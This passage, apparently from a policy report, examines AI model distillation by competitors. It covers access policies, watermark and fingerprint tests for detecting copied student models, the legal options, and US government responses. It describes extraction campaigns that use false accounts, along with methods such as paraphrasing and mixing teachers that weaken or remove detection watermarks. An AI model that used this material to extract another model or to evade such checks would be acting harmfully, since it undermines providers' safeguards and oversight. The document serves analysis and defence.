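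Covert restrictions can also damage research. Dent (2026) reported in *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* that Anthropic was withdrawing a policy that had discreetly hampered researchers who used Claude Fable 5 to create competing models. Someone measuring how well the model could help with AI research might have mistaken the restriction for a lack of ability.

Toner warned Congress that concerns about intellectual property must not become an excuse to withhold information the public needs to understand AI's risks. She described one option in which an independent auditor works inside the company under a confidentiality agreement. This can give the auditor more information than an API would, without giving copiers the same access. This arrangement suits a small number of formal evaluations better than the open-ended work of hundreds of academic groups.

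Providers' terms of use typically forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models. Whether or not a court would enforce such a ban, it can deter a cautious company without a lawsuit. For example, a start-up might use a provider's model to label legal documents and then train a small search model on the labels. If the provider later launches its own legal search service, the start-up's model may then count as a competing one. Customers can't easily predict such conflicts, because a provider of general-purpose AI may eventually compete in almost any field where they use its models. The ban can also keep customers dependent on the API when a small model of their own would be cheaper and more private.

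Providers argue that competitors should not be able to imitate an expensive model for a fraction of the cost, because that would weaken the incentive to develop the next one. Some also offer authorised distillation to customers who want smaller models. Anthropic gave up revenue by refusing copiers' traffic, which is evidence that providers do not restrict access purely for short-term gain, but a company might still accept a loss today to protect its market position later.

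Providers that object to having their models copied also face objections to how they obtained their own data. Toner lists text scraped from the internet among the main ingredients of leading models, and many of the people who wrote that text never agreed to its use. Providers can reply that a copy of a model's abilities competes with the original more directly than a model competes with any single web page, but many writers and publishers would dispute that.

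Maldonado, in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation*, takes the threat seriously but asks for a calibrated response that avoids harming the wider AI industry. Toner says some countermeasures could also make US companies less competitive. A customer who tires of identity checks and broken integrations may switch to a model with downloadable parameters, possibly one published by a company that the provider accuses of copying.

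### Comparing access policies

A provider could compare policies by estimating how much useful work each one prevents for every copied exchange it stops. Suppose honest customers make 1 billion exchanges a month and copiers make 10 million. In the table, which uses invented figures, each policy replaces or adds to the one above it. The figures are cumulative except in the last column, which shows the additional honest exchanges lost for each additional copied exchange prevented.

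| Policy | Honest exchanges lost | Copied exchanges prevented | Additional loss per additional exchange prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment check | 5 million | 2 million | 2.5 |
| Identity check for unusual accounts | 9 million | 5 million | 1.3 |
| Identity check for every account | 60 million | 6.5 million | 34 |
| Approved organisations only | 900 million | 9.5 million | 280 |

If an honest exchange is worth 10 cents and a copied one does 50 cents of harm, the provider should accept losing up to five honest exchanges to prevent one copied exchange. With those values, the provider of a cheap general model should adopt only the first two policies. If the model has dangerous abilities and each copied exchange does $40 of expected harm, the limit rises to 400, which justifies serving only approved organisations.

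However, harm may not increase steadily with each exchange. Suppose a million exchanges are enough to teach a student model a dangerous skill. Checking every account's identity would still let copiers collect 3.5 million a month, so it would delay them by days or weeks. Limiting access to approved organisations would let them collect 500,000 a month, so they would need two months, giving the provider more time to find them. A provider therefore needs to know how much data a copier requires to reproduce a dangerous ability, but there is little public evidence on this.

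The comparison should also include effects beyond copying. Toner recommends measures that help against several threats at once, and identity checks can also hinder fraud and cyberattacks. But a policy prevents less harm if copiers move to another provider's model. Anthropic has urged other companies to strengthen their defences for that reason. Moving is easiest when the model has many close substitutes.

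The work lost to access checks is hard to measure because people who give up during registration leave few records. A provider could introduce a check for a random half of new accounts and compare how much ordinary work the two groups do. Revenue alone would measure the difference poorly, because a customer who leaves for a rival may still finish the job, while a researcher studying that particular model may have to abandon the project.

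## Testing whether a model was trained on another's outputs

A provider that misses a copying campaign may suspect it only when a rival releases a surprisingly capable model. Testing that model cannot undo the copying, but it can provide the evidence needed for a penalty, and copiers who expect to be identified have more to lose. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (Szyller, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes this approach as defence by deterrence, which accepts that someone will eventually copy the model. Some tests look for a pattern the provider planted in its outputs, while others compare how the two models behave.

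### How a student inherits a watermark

A watermark is a detectable statistical pattern in a model's outputs. In one widely studied scheme, the provider keeps a secret key. Before the model writes each token, a program uses the key and the previous one or two tokens to select part of the vocabulary, for example half of it. The model then slightly raises the score of every token in that set. The set might include "mild" but not "warm" after "the weather is", and it would change after a different phrase. The text reads normally, but anyone with the key can reconstruct the sets and count how many tokens fall in them.

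Researchers developed such watermarks to identify AI-written text. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) showed in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* that the watermarks can also identify a student model. They watermarked 100,000 instructions and answers from a Llama 2 chat model and trained an older Llama model on them. The student learned the teacher's word choices, including those the watermark had influenced, and so reproduced the pattern faintly. The watermark had little effect on the student's average benchmark score.

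If the suspect model's parameters are public, the provider can run watermarked text through it and check whether the token it predicts at each position is in the favoured set. This tests the suspect in the contexts where it would most likely have learned the pattern. If the suspect is available only through an API, the provider has to prompt it and examine its output. Sander and colleagues scored 600,000 tokens this way, which they estimate would take about 10,000 queries.

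### A worked test

Suppose the favoured set always holds half the vocabulary, and a provider scores 10,000 independent tokens from a suspect model. A model with no connection to the watermark would choose a favoured token half the time, or about 5,000 times. The standard deviation of that count is √(10,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 50. If the provider counts 5,200 favoured tokens, the excess is 200, so *z* = 200/50 = 4. An unconnected model would produce an excess at least this large about once in 32,000 tests.

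*Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a more cautious formula, exp(−2*n*(*g* − *γ*)²), where *n* is the number of tokens, *g* is the favoured share observed and *γ* is the share expected. The formula gives an upper limit on the probability without approximating the count with a bell curve. Here that limit is exp(−8), or about one in 3,000.

A result of *z* = 4 is good evidence that the suspect learned from watermarked text, directly or through another model. An unconnected model would score this high by chance in about one in 32,000 tests, but that is not the chance that the suspect is innocent. A provider that checked 1,000 unconnected models against 30 keys each should expect about one such result. The test also cannot show how much watermarked text the suspect learned from, who collected it or whether they had permission.

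The calculation assumes that the tokens are independent, so repetition can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the 10,000 tokens were 2,500 distinct cases, each counted four times. The standard deviation would be 100 and *z* would be 2, which happens by chance about once in 44 tests. Language models repeat themselves, and they also repeat their prompts, which may contain watermarked text. When Sander and colleagues did not correct for repetition of the prompt, their API test gave an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ for models that had not been trained on watermarked text. Counting each sequence once, and leaving out those already in the prompt or other preceding text, removed the error.

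### When the pattern becomes too faint

The strength of the evidence depends on how much of the student's training data carried the watermark and on what the provider can examine. The table gives Sander and colleagues' results, with the probability that a model not trained on watermarked outputs would produce a signal at least as strong.

| What the provider knows | Suspect with public parameters | Suspect available only through an API |
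|---|---|---|
| Which exchanges the copier collected | Below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% of the data marked | Below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked |
| Only the general kind of text | Below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked | Below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked |

The test is also stronger when the provider knows some of the student's training data. When 5% of that data was marked and the student's parameters were public, the probability was about 10⁻⁶ if one in 1,000 of the provider's test texts had been in the training data, and 10⁻¹⁶ if one in 20 had. A provider that has linked a copier's accounts can therefore run a much stronger test later, using the outputs those accounts received.

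These students were trained only briefly, on 14 million tokens, and further training weakens the signal. In another experiment, with 10% of the data marked, a second round of training on human-written text raised the probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. That is still strong evidence, but a large company would train its model much further, including with reinforcement learning.

How well a student learns a watermark also depends on how many previous tokens determine the favoured set. With one, the same combinations recur often and the student learns them well. With four, most combinations are rare. In a test of 30,000 tokens from students trained entirely on marked text, Sander and colleagues obtained a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁴ with one previous token and only about 0.04 with four. A watermark that is easy to detect in text can therefore leave almost no trace in a student.

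*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies copiers who try to remove the pattern. The team included researchers at Zhipu, one of the companies Anthropic later accused of distillation. The team trained student models on 200,000 questions and answers from a watermarked teacher. They tested the scheme described above and SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind watermark that Google uses in its Gemini chatbots.

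| Watermark, each using one previous token | Tokens tested | Probability without paraphrasing | Probability after ordinary paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured-set scheme | 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.002 |
| Favoured-set scheme | 30,000 | 8 × 10⁻⁷⁹ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| SynthID-Text | 10,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.11 |
| SynthID-Text | 30,000 | 2 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0.015 |

Testing more tokens recovers some of the lost evidence. Paraphrasing also made the student less capable. Its conversational score fell from 3.99 to 3.40 out of 10 with the favoured-set scheme and from 4.24 to 3.05 with SynthID-Text, compared with 2.64 before distillation. But methods designed to remove the watermark reduced the signal to about the level of an unwatermarked model, and one of them did so with little or no loss of ability.

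A copier can weaken the pattern unintentionally by training on more than one teacher. When Pan and colleagues took half the training data from a teacher with the favoured-set watermark and half from one with SynthID-Text, the probability rose from 4 × 10⁻²⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁹ for the first watermark and from 7 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.003 for the second. When two teachers had exactly opposite favoured sets, their watermarks cancelled out. That case is artificial, but adding more teachers with random keys also made detection harder and left the student's ability about the same. This is a practical problem for providers, because the US agencies say that Chinese companies have distilled several American models at once.

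### Choosing a pattern that students learn

An ordinary watermark raises the score of every favoured token by the same amount, including tokens the student would hardly ever write in that position. Antidistillation fingerprinting concentrates on tokens that are more likely to affect the student. Xu and colleagues adapted it from antidistillation sampling, but to mark the student rather than make it less capable.

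The provider runs a small proxy student alongside the teacher. If the proxy gives token *t* a probability *q*ₜ, and the favoured tokens have a combined probability *L*, the method changes the teacher's score for *t* in proportion to:

- *q*ₜ(1 − *L*) if *t* is in the favoured set
- −*q*ₜ*L* if it is not

Suppose the proxy gives "so" a probability of 0.5, "thus" 0.3 and "hence" 0.1, and the favoured set contains "so" and "hence". Then *L* is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. The adjustments are +0.20 for "so", +0.04 for "hence" and −0.18 for "thus". A favoured word that makes no sense in the sentence has a probability near zero, so its score barely changes. To test a suspect model, the provider counts favoured tokens as before.

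Xu and colleagues compared fingerprinting with an ordinary watermark on grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. They trained 100 students on marked answers for each method and another 100 on unmarked answers. In the most realistic setting, the provider could query the student only through an API, did not know its training data and had used a different model as the proxy. With the threshold set to flag none of the unmarked students, fingerprinting identified 55% of the marked ones, compared with 24% for the ordinary watermark.

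Even so, the test missed nearly half of the copies. It raised no false alarms among 100 students that weren't trained on the teacher's outputs, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The teacher's accuracy was only 67% with fingerprinting, whereas Allouah and colleagues measured 87% for the same teacher without a defence, although their set-up may have differed. A provider would hesitate to impose such a loss of accuracy on every customer.

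The provider could mark only the answers it sends to suspected copiers, but the student's data would then include many unmarked answers. The signal from both methods weakened as the share of marked answers fell, and fingerprinting lost its advantage when that share was very small.

### Tests without a planted pattern

A provider may suspect that another model was trained on its unmarked outputs. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposes a test for image classifiers that uses the original model's private training data. A classifier tends to be slightly more certain about images it trained on than about similar new ones, and a copy inherits some of that extra certainty. A single image provides almost no evidence, so the test pools many. In one theoretical example, a test on one image was right 52.6% of the time, while a pooled test was almost always right. In experiments,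 the owner could identify copies with more than 99% confidence by revealing 50 training images.

But an independently trained model can also be unusually confident about those images if it was trained on similar ones. Szyller and colleagues proved that dataset inference can wrongly flag a model as a copy when its training data came from the same source as the owner's but did not overlap with it. In an experiment in *MOVE* (2022), the method misidentified, with high confidence, each of two independently trained classifiers as a copy of the other. Dataset inference can also miss real copies. Szyller and colleagues hid a stolen model from it by training the model to resist small changes to its inputs, which reduced the model's accuracy by about 6 to 13 percentage points.

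Language models make the problem worse, because their developers train on much of the same public text. Recent tests therefore look for traces of the teacher's outputs instead of its training data. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026) compares a suspect model with two groups of models that the auditor trains, one on the teacher's reasoning and the other on reference answers to the same questions. The auditor then measures how well each model predicts the teacher's reasoning and checks which group the suspect resembles.

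With 50 models in each group and 500 questions, the test identified every distilled suspect and cleared every independent one. It still identified suspects trained on paraphrased reasoning, though less clearly. But with 50 innocent models for comparison, the test can't produce a probability below 1/51, or about 2%. Reaching one in 10,000 would take 9,999 innocent models, which would be extremely expensive if the models were large. The auditor also needs some of the copier's actual queries and must train its models the same way as the suspect. A harder trial would include innocent models that had learned from a different teacher's reasoning.

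*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the suspect with an earlier version of itself. Several candidate teachers answer the same public questions, and the auditor measures how much better the suspect predicts each teacher's answers than its earlier version did. Suppose the average prediction error fell from 1.2 to 0.9 on teacher A's answers and from 0.8 to 0.7 on teacher B's. The suspect still predicts B better, perhaps because B's writing is simpler, but its predictions of A improved more.

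They tried this on seven publicly released models known to have learned from DeepSeek's R1. Among ten candidate teachers, the method ranked R1 first for all seven. When they used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning, the method ranked R1 first for none of them. Outsiders would therefore struggle to test for copying from a teacher whose reasoning is hidden. The provider can use its own reasoning traces, but they will help less if the copier trained on summaries or reconstructions of them.

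Ranking candidates is also easier than deciding whether any of them was the teacher, because that decision needs a threshold, and one that suits one teacher may be wrong for another. Rawat and colleagues tested 19 students with the true teacher removed from the list of candidates and a threshold set without examples from that teacher. The method wrongly identified another candidate as the teacher in five cases. It also detected only one of the seven students whose teacher did not write long reasoning traces.

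The same paper examines models whose origins are in dispute. Alibaba's QwQ-32B appeared to have moved towards R1 after an earlier preview version. R1 showed signs of influence from OpenAI's o1 or from that QwQ preview. The paper calls these findings preliminary. One of its authors works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, the closest matches were R1 and the QwQ preview. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI copied either, since all three might have learned from o1. The researchers also had no suitable earlier version of GPT-OSS, so they had to use the much older GPT-2 XL.

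### Innocent explanations

A suspect model can resemble a teacher even if its developer never distilled that teacher. Patterns planted in the teacher's outputs can help rule out some other explanations for the resemblance, but not all.

| Explanation | Could it transmit a watermark? | Could it make behaviour similar? | What could help to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public web contained the teacher's outputs | Yes, if those outputs were marked | Yes | Testing other models that learned from similar web data |
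| Both models started from the same base model | Only if the base model learned from marked text | Yes | Testing the base model |
| Both models learned from a third model | Only if the third model carries the mark | Yes | Comparing both with the third model |
| The developer bought or licensed the data | Yes | Yes | Purchase records and the terms of sale |

Developers may not know which models influenced theirs. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) traced the published origins of four model releases and found 1,060 dependencies on other models and datasets, in chains of up to eight steps. The developers did not know about several of these. For example, some of the training data for DR Tulu, an open model, traces back to Claude Sonnet 3.7 through another source, ScholarQA. The true number is probably higher, because the paper counted only documented dependencies.

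Sander and colleagues describe another indirect route, in which people hired to write training examples use ChatGPT to produce them. A model trained on those examples could pick up a watermark even if the developer that bought them had never used the provider's API and didn't know where the text came from. Other buyers may know the source, as Anthropic's account of SenseTime's transcript purchases suggests. A test of the model would give the same result in both cases.

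A provider can narrow down where a student picked up the pattern by using a separate key for answers to suspected accounts. If the student carries that key's pattern, ordinary web pages are an unlikely source, because few of them would contain those answers. Using a different key for each group of accounts could also show which group supplied the data, but the provider would have to allow for the number of keys it tests. With 500 keys, the chance of at least one false match as strong as *z* = 4 would be about 1.6%, compared with one in 32,000 for a single key.

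### Evidence from logs and from the model

Public attributions so far have relied on providers' own logs. Logs can link a company to the collection of a million coding answers, but they cannot show whether the company used those answers to train a model or to compare products. A test on the finished model can help answer that question, but it cannot identify who opened the accounts.

The two kinds of evidence are therefore stronger together. Logs also supply the exchanges that make watermark tests more sensitive, and a provider might be able to find out which of those exchanges the copier used for training. *Detecting Distillation Data from Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that distilled models choose tokens with near certainty more often when they answer questions from their training data than when they answer other questions.

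Outsiders can check a test on a model more easily than a company's private logs, particularly if the model's parameters are public. The provider could give its key to an independent laboratory, which would repeat the count. The laboratory would need to know that the provider had not chosen the key after seeing the suspect model, since about three in every 100,000 random keys would reach *z* = 4 by chance. The provider could show this by publishing a hash of the key before using the watermark, because a different key would not match the hash.

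A developer could also keep evidence of its training in case it is later accused. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed saving intermediate versions of a model during training, along with the order of the training data. An auditor can then repeat selected steps and check that they lead from one saved version to the next. The paper argued that faking such a record by working backwards from a finished model would take at least as much computation as training it. The record would show which data the developer trained on, but the auditor would still have to find out where that data came from.

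## Deterring copiers through law and government action

Proving that a company copied a model does little to deter it unless a penalty may follow. A court could award damages, or a government could cut the company off from chips, customers or banks. American providers and officials have discussed such penalties since early 2026, but copiers have so far faced little beyond closed accounts and public accusations.

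### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a company weighs only money. A copy is worth *V* to it and costs *C* to make, and there is a probability *p* that it will later pay a penalty *F*. The company copies the model if

*V* − *C* > *pF*

If *V* is $50 million and *C* is $1 million, the company gains $49 million before any penalty. With a 10% chance of a penalty, it expects to pay a tenth of *F*, so *F* has to exceed $490 million to deter it.

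| Chance of a penalty | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|
| 1% | $4.9 billion |
| 10% | $490 million |
| 25% | $196 million |
| 50% | $98 million |
| 100% | $49 million |

Suppose a provider has an 80% chance of noticing the campaign and then a 50% chance of proving which company ran it, after which a court or government has a 25% chance of imposing a penalty and collecting it. Multiplying these gives the 10% in the example. If the provider noticed every campaign, the overall chance would rise only to 12.5%, and the penalty would still have to exceed $392 million. If the provider still noticed 80% of campaigns but enforcement succeeded 75% of the time, the overall chance would be 30% and the required penalty would fall to about $163 million.

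If the chance of a penalty is 10%, every $1 million that technical defences add to the cost of copying lowers the penalty needed to deter it by $10 million.

The calculation no longer holds if US courts and agencies can't reach enough of the company's assets. If they can seize only $20 million, even a certain penalty leaves the company $29 million better off. State backing has a similar effect, because a government may value the copy more than the company does and may cover the company's losses. The US agencies' claim that Beijing likely knew about the campaigns falls well short of showing such backing.

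A threat is also weak if the company expects punishment anyway. Suppose a Chinese AI company believes it has a 50% chance of facing US sanctions whatever it does, and a 60% chance if it copies American models. Copying adds only ten percentage points to the risk, so the penalty would still have to exceed $490 million. The US would have to convince such a company that it can avoid sanctions by not copying.

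### Breach of contract

Distillation is not itself illegal, as Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out. A provider that sues must therefore base its claim on how the copier obtained or used the outputs. The most obvious claim is breach of contract, since providers' terms usually forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs.

To win substantial damages, the provider would have to show how much money the breach cost it. If a rival's model took some of its customers, the provider would have to estimate how many would have stayed had the rival trained without the copied data. The provider's terms could instead fix the damages in advance. The social network X, for example, sets damages of $15,000 for every million posts collected in breach of its terms. At the same rate per exchange, damages for the 151 million exchanges that Anthropic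 attributed to Alibaba would be about $2.3 million. A provider could set a higher rate, but courts can refuse to enforce a fixed sum that is far above the likely loss.

Copyright law may block the claim. Section 301 of the US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright, and courts disagree about when that includes contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a licence that limited how a buyer could use a database of telephone listings. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a website's claim that Google had broken its terms by copying song lyrics. A federal judge in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, dismissed X's claims over scraped posts in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), largely because they conflicted with copyright law.

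In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubted that the terms were enforceable, especially clauses that restrict competition. They also noted that developers had suspended accounts but had not sued for damages or an injunction. As of early December 2026, no provider appears to have sued an accused company over distillation, although a suit could have gone unnoticed.

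A contract also binds only those who agree to it. A company that buys transcripts from an intermediary, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, may never have accepted the provider's terms. The provider could sue the intermediary, or try to show that the buyer encouraged the breach. Even if it won in an American court, it would have to find assets outside China, because Chinese courts rarely enforce American judgments. That is more realistic against Alibaba, which does business around the world, than against a company that operates almost entirely in China.

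### Copyright and trade secrets

Copyright in the outputs would be more useful than a contract because it binds people who never agreed to anything, but most of a language model's answers probably have no copyright owner. US copyright requires a human author, as the federal appeals court in Washington confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), which concerned a picture that its owner said a machine had made on its own. Even if an answer had copyright, OpenAI's terms assign any rights in it to the customer.

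Copyright also protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and a student model may learn how to fix a type of bug without ever reproducing the teacher's wording. AI companies have a further reason to avoid claiming that distillation infringes copyright. They defend their own training on books and web pages as fair use, and a ruling in favour of that claim could help the authors and publishers who are suing them.

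Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The main US federal statute, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, allows reverse engineering but forbids acquiring a secret through "improper means", which include misrepresentation. A copier that studies answers it bought honestly is probably reverse engineering, but one that opens thousands of accounts under false names is more likely to be found to have used improper means.

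The provider still has to identify a trade secret. No single answer from the model qualifies, because the provider sells its answers to strangers. But in *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court in Atlanta held that taking public answers in bulk could amount to taking a trade secret. Compulife offered free life-insurance quotes online from a private database, and a hacker working for its competitors used a program to collect more than 43 million of them. The court reasoned that permission to look up quotes by hand did not necessarily include permission to copy so much of the database by machine. In 2024 it upheld a finding against the competitors.

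A model's abilities may be harder to protect as a trade secret than Compulife's database, because the database holds a fixed set of entries, while a model can produce endless new answers. A student model may also learn a skill without storing any particular part of the original. Hidden reasoning traces are a better candidate, because providers encrypt them and train their models not to reveal them. In Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, an analyst at the Law Reform Institute calls it a novel question whether extracted outputs count as trade secrets. The same doubt affects the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which provides for sanctions against foreigners who steal trade secrets.

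### Unauthorised access and fraud

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, covers people who access a computer without authorisation. The Supreme Court interpreted it narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), holding that a police officer who searched a licence-plate database in return for money had not violated it, because he was entitled to use the database, though not for that purpose. A customer who opens an account honestly and then trains a competing model on the answers probably does not violate the Act either.

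A copier that returns after a ban is in a weaker legal position. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the federal appeals court in San Francisco held that a company broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. Facebook had also blocked the company's network addresses. A provider can therefore strengthen a future case by formally banning a company from the service. To sue, the provider must also show at least $5,000 of loss in a year. The cost of investigating the intrusion counts toward that amount, but the value of the copied abilities probably does not.

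A copier that lied to gain access might be prosecuted for wire fraud, which requires a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. Paying full price would not rule out fraud, because the Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that the victim need not lose money overall. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers are property. Cases involving stolen payment cards or API keys would be simpler, though the defendant would often be the operator of a proxy network and not the AI company it served.

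According to Just Security, unauthorised access fits a criminal case more directly than trade-secret theft does, but any indictment of people in China would probably be hard to enforce. The US has no extradition treaty with China. An indictment could still stop a named engineer from travelling or taking a job abroad.

Congress could make the law clearer. Benjamin Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, recommended in May 2025 that it consider criminalising intentional distillation that violates terms of service. Companies write those terms themselves, so a broad law could turn a start-up's contract dispute or a researcher's experiment into a crime. A law limited to using false identities or regaining access after a ban would cover most of the disclosed campaigns with less risk to others.

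### Government action so far

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum known as NSTM-4. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* quotes its main commitments, which are to share information about foreign campaigns with US AI companies, help those companies coordinate, develop best practices with them, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign copiers accountable. The memorandum announced no penalties. The next day the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn other governments about DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent a formal message to Beijing.

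The September joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI is voluntary guidance for providers. Besides better detection and more sharing of evidence, the agencies recommend subtly altering responses to suspected copiers to make the data less useful. They thereby endorse selective antidistillation, despite the risk to wrongly suspected customers. The agencies also report that copiers have systems for checking data quality, partly to detect such countermeasures.

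The most important bill in Congress is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, H.R. 8283. According to CNAS, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on 22 April. As Just Security describes the bill, it would have four main effects:

- Within 180 days, the government would identify foreign organisations that extract US models and the proxy operators that help them.
- It would publish their names in an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" and update its report to Congress every year for three years.
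- Officials would vote on whether to add each organisation to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations subject to special export restrictions.
- The president could freeze the organisations' property in the US, but would not have to.

The Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimates in *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* that the bill would cost about $35 million through 2031. On 15 November, Hansen (2026) was still calling on the government to pass the bill and put the accused companies on the Entity List, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a more modest bill from October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance for companies.

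| Measure | Status | Penalty for distillation so far |
|---|---|---|
| NSTM-4 | Administration policy since April 2026 | None |
| Diplomatic warnings | Reportedly used since April 2026 | None beyond the warning |
| Joint advisory | Published in September 2026, voluntary | Public naming of six companies |
| H.R. 8283 | Proposed, approved in committee | None |
| Guidance bill | Proposed in October 2026 | None |
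| Entity List | In force and used for other reasons | None by mid-October 2026 |
| Sanctions that freeze property | Existing power, threatened | None known |
| Licences for chips in overseas data centres | In force since 19 November 2026 | Indirect, through access to computing power |

The Commerce Department added Zhipu, one of the accused companies, to the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reported in mid-October that the department had not listed any company over distillation. Listing requires only "reasonable cause to believe" that an organisation threatens US security or foreign-policy interests, so the agencies could act on evidence that would not win a lawsuit. But a listing mainly restricts what American companies may ship to the listed company, which can try to get around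 it. Just Security cites findings by the research company Kharon that listed Chinese firms set up unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

### Restrictions on chips

The strongest recent measure restricts access to computing power. Chinese companies can use American chips without importing them by renting time in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department's new rule requires a licence to ship US chips to a data centre outside the US if that centre gives companies from China and other embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing power. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips or 330 of its newer B200s.

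DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took 2.79 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. That would take 750 chips about five months. Fine-tuning an existing model on copied data takes far less computation. Training a 32-billion-parameter student model once through 4 billion tokens of copied data requires about 8 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. The same 750 chips could finish in under an hour. The rule therefore restricts the building of large new models much more than distillation into existing ones.

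Chip restrictions could make distillation more attractive, because copied data saves computing power. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, carried by Deccan Chronicle, found increasingly sophisticated uses of American models' outputs as China tries to offset the restrictions. But a company needs computing power to get the most out of the data, particularly for reinforcement learning, so a severe shortage could make copying less valuable. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends that the government address distillation and access to chips together and add specific ways to hold copiers accountable.

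### The dispute over stronger penalties

Advocates of stronger penalties argue that copiers gain a great deal and risk almost nothing. Just Security proposes to raise the risk in stages. The US would first put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. It would then forbid American cloud companies to sell them computing power for training, and freeze the assets of proxy operators and of individual executives and engineers who took part. If the companies continued, it would freeze their own assets too. At each stage the government would say what a company must do to have the restrictions lifted. A company that would otherwise expect punishment whatever it did would then have a reason to stop, provided it believed the promise.

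CNAS also wants firmer action and argues that policymakers cannot wait for complete information. It treats the companies' heavy investment in distillation as evidence that copying benefits them, but that investment does not show how large a penalty would stop the copying, or whether a penalty would do more good than harm.

These measures could do considerable harm to the US. American cloud platforms sell access to open models from DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, and many American products run on these models, so freezing the companies' assets would raise difficult legal questions for businesses that use them. Industry groups have already complained about the work that H.R. 8283 would create for cloud providers. Just Security warns that China could retaliate by restricting exports of rare earths, which the US cannot yet process in sufficient quantity.

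Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has put more emphasis on technical defences. Semafor reports that he called national competitiveness a reasonable public concern but said that in solving distillation, "ultimately, there is a technical question." OpenAI had asked the government for help, so he was probably not rejecting government action. Technical defences work on copiers whom no court can reach, but they leave the copier free to try again or to turn to a provider with weaker defences.

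Critics suspect that AI companies are using a security problem to hold back competitors. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic cited distillation when it called for tighter export controls. Such controls would also hurt Chinese companies that had copied nothing. In the same month, Axios reported that parts of the administration wanted to restrict Chinese open models in the US, and that supporters of competition were worried because American companies increasingly use these cheaper models. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to want someone else to check its evidence, though it does not make that evidence false. Just Security acknowledges that the public debate has relied on disclosures by the companies that were copied, and sees the assessment required by H.R. 8283 as a way to establish how much each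 accused company depends on distillation.

Another objection is that AI companies trained their own models on other people's work without asking. After Anthropic's February disclosure, Elon Musk called the company "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale." Just Security replies that the copiers used fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions, and that people whose work American companies used can sue them in US courts. Some have done so successfully. In a case brought by authors, a federal judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Both disputes could be treated consistently by following the ruling and judging how a company obtained material separately from whether it may learn from it. By that standard, providers have a stronger complaint about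 false identities and stolen cards than about distillation itself.

China's government and state media reject the American case. Besides the embassy's denial, China Daily published a warning to Washington on 27 July in *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, quoted experts who said that the US feared losing its technological dominance and that restrictions would not halt China's progress. The companies have said less. Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) and Moonshot did not immediately respond when Reuters asked them about distillation in November. Opinion within China varies, however. CNAS quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, who said that Chinese AI companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts."

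### Whether copiers have changed their behaviour

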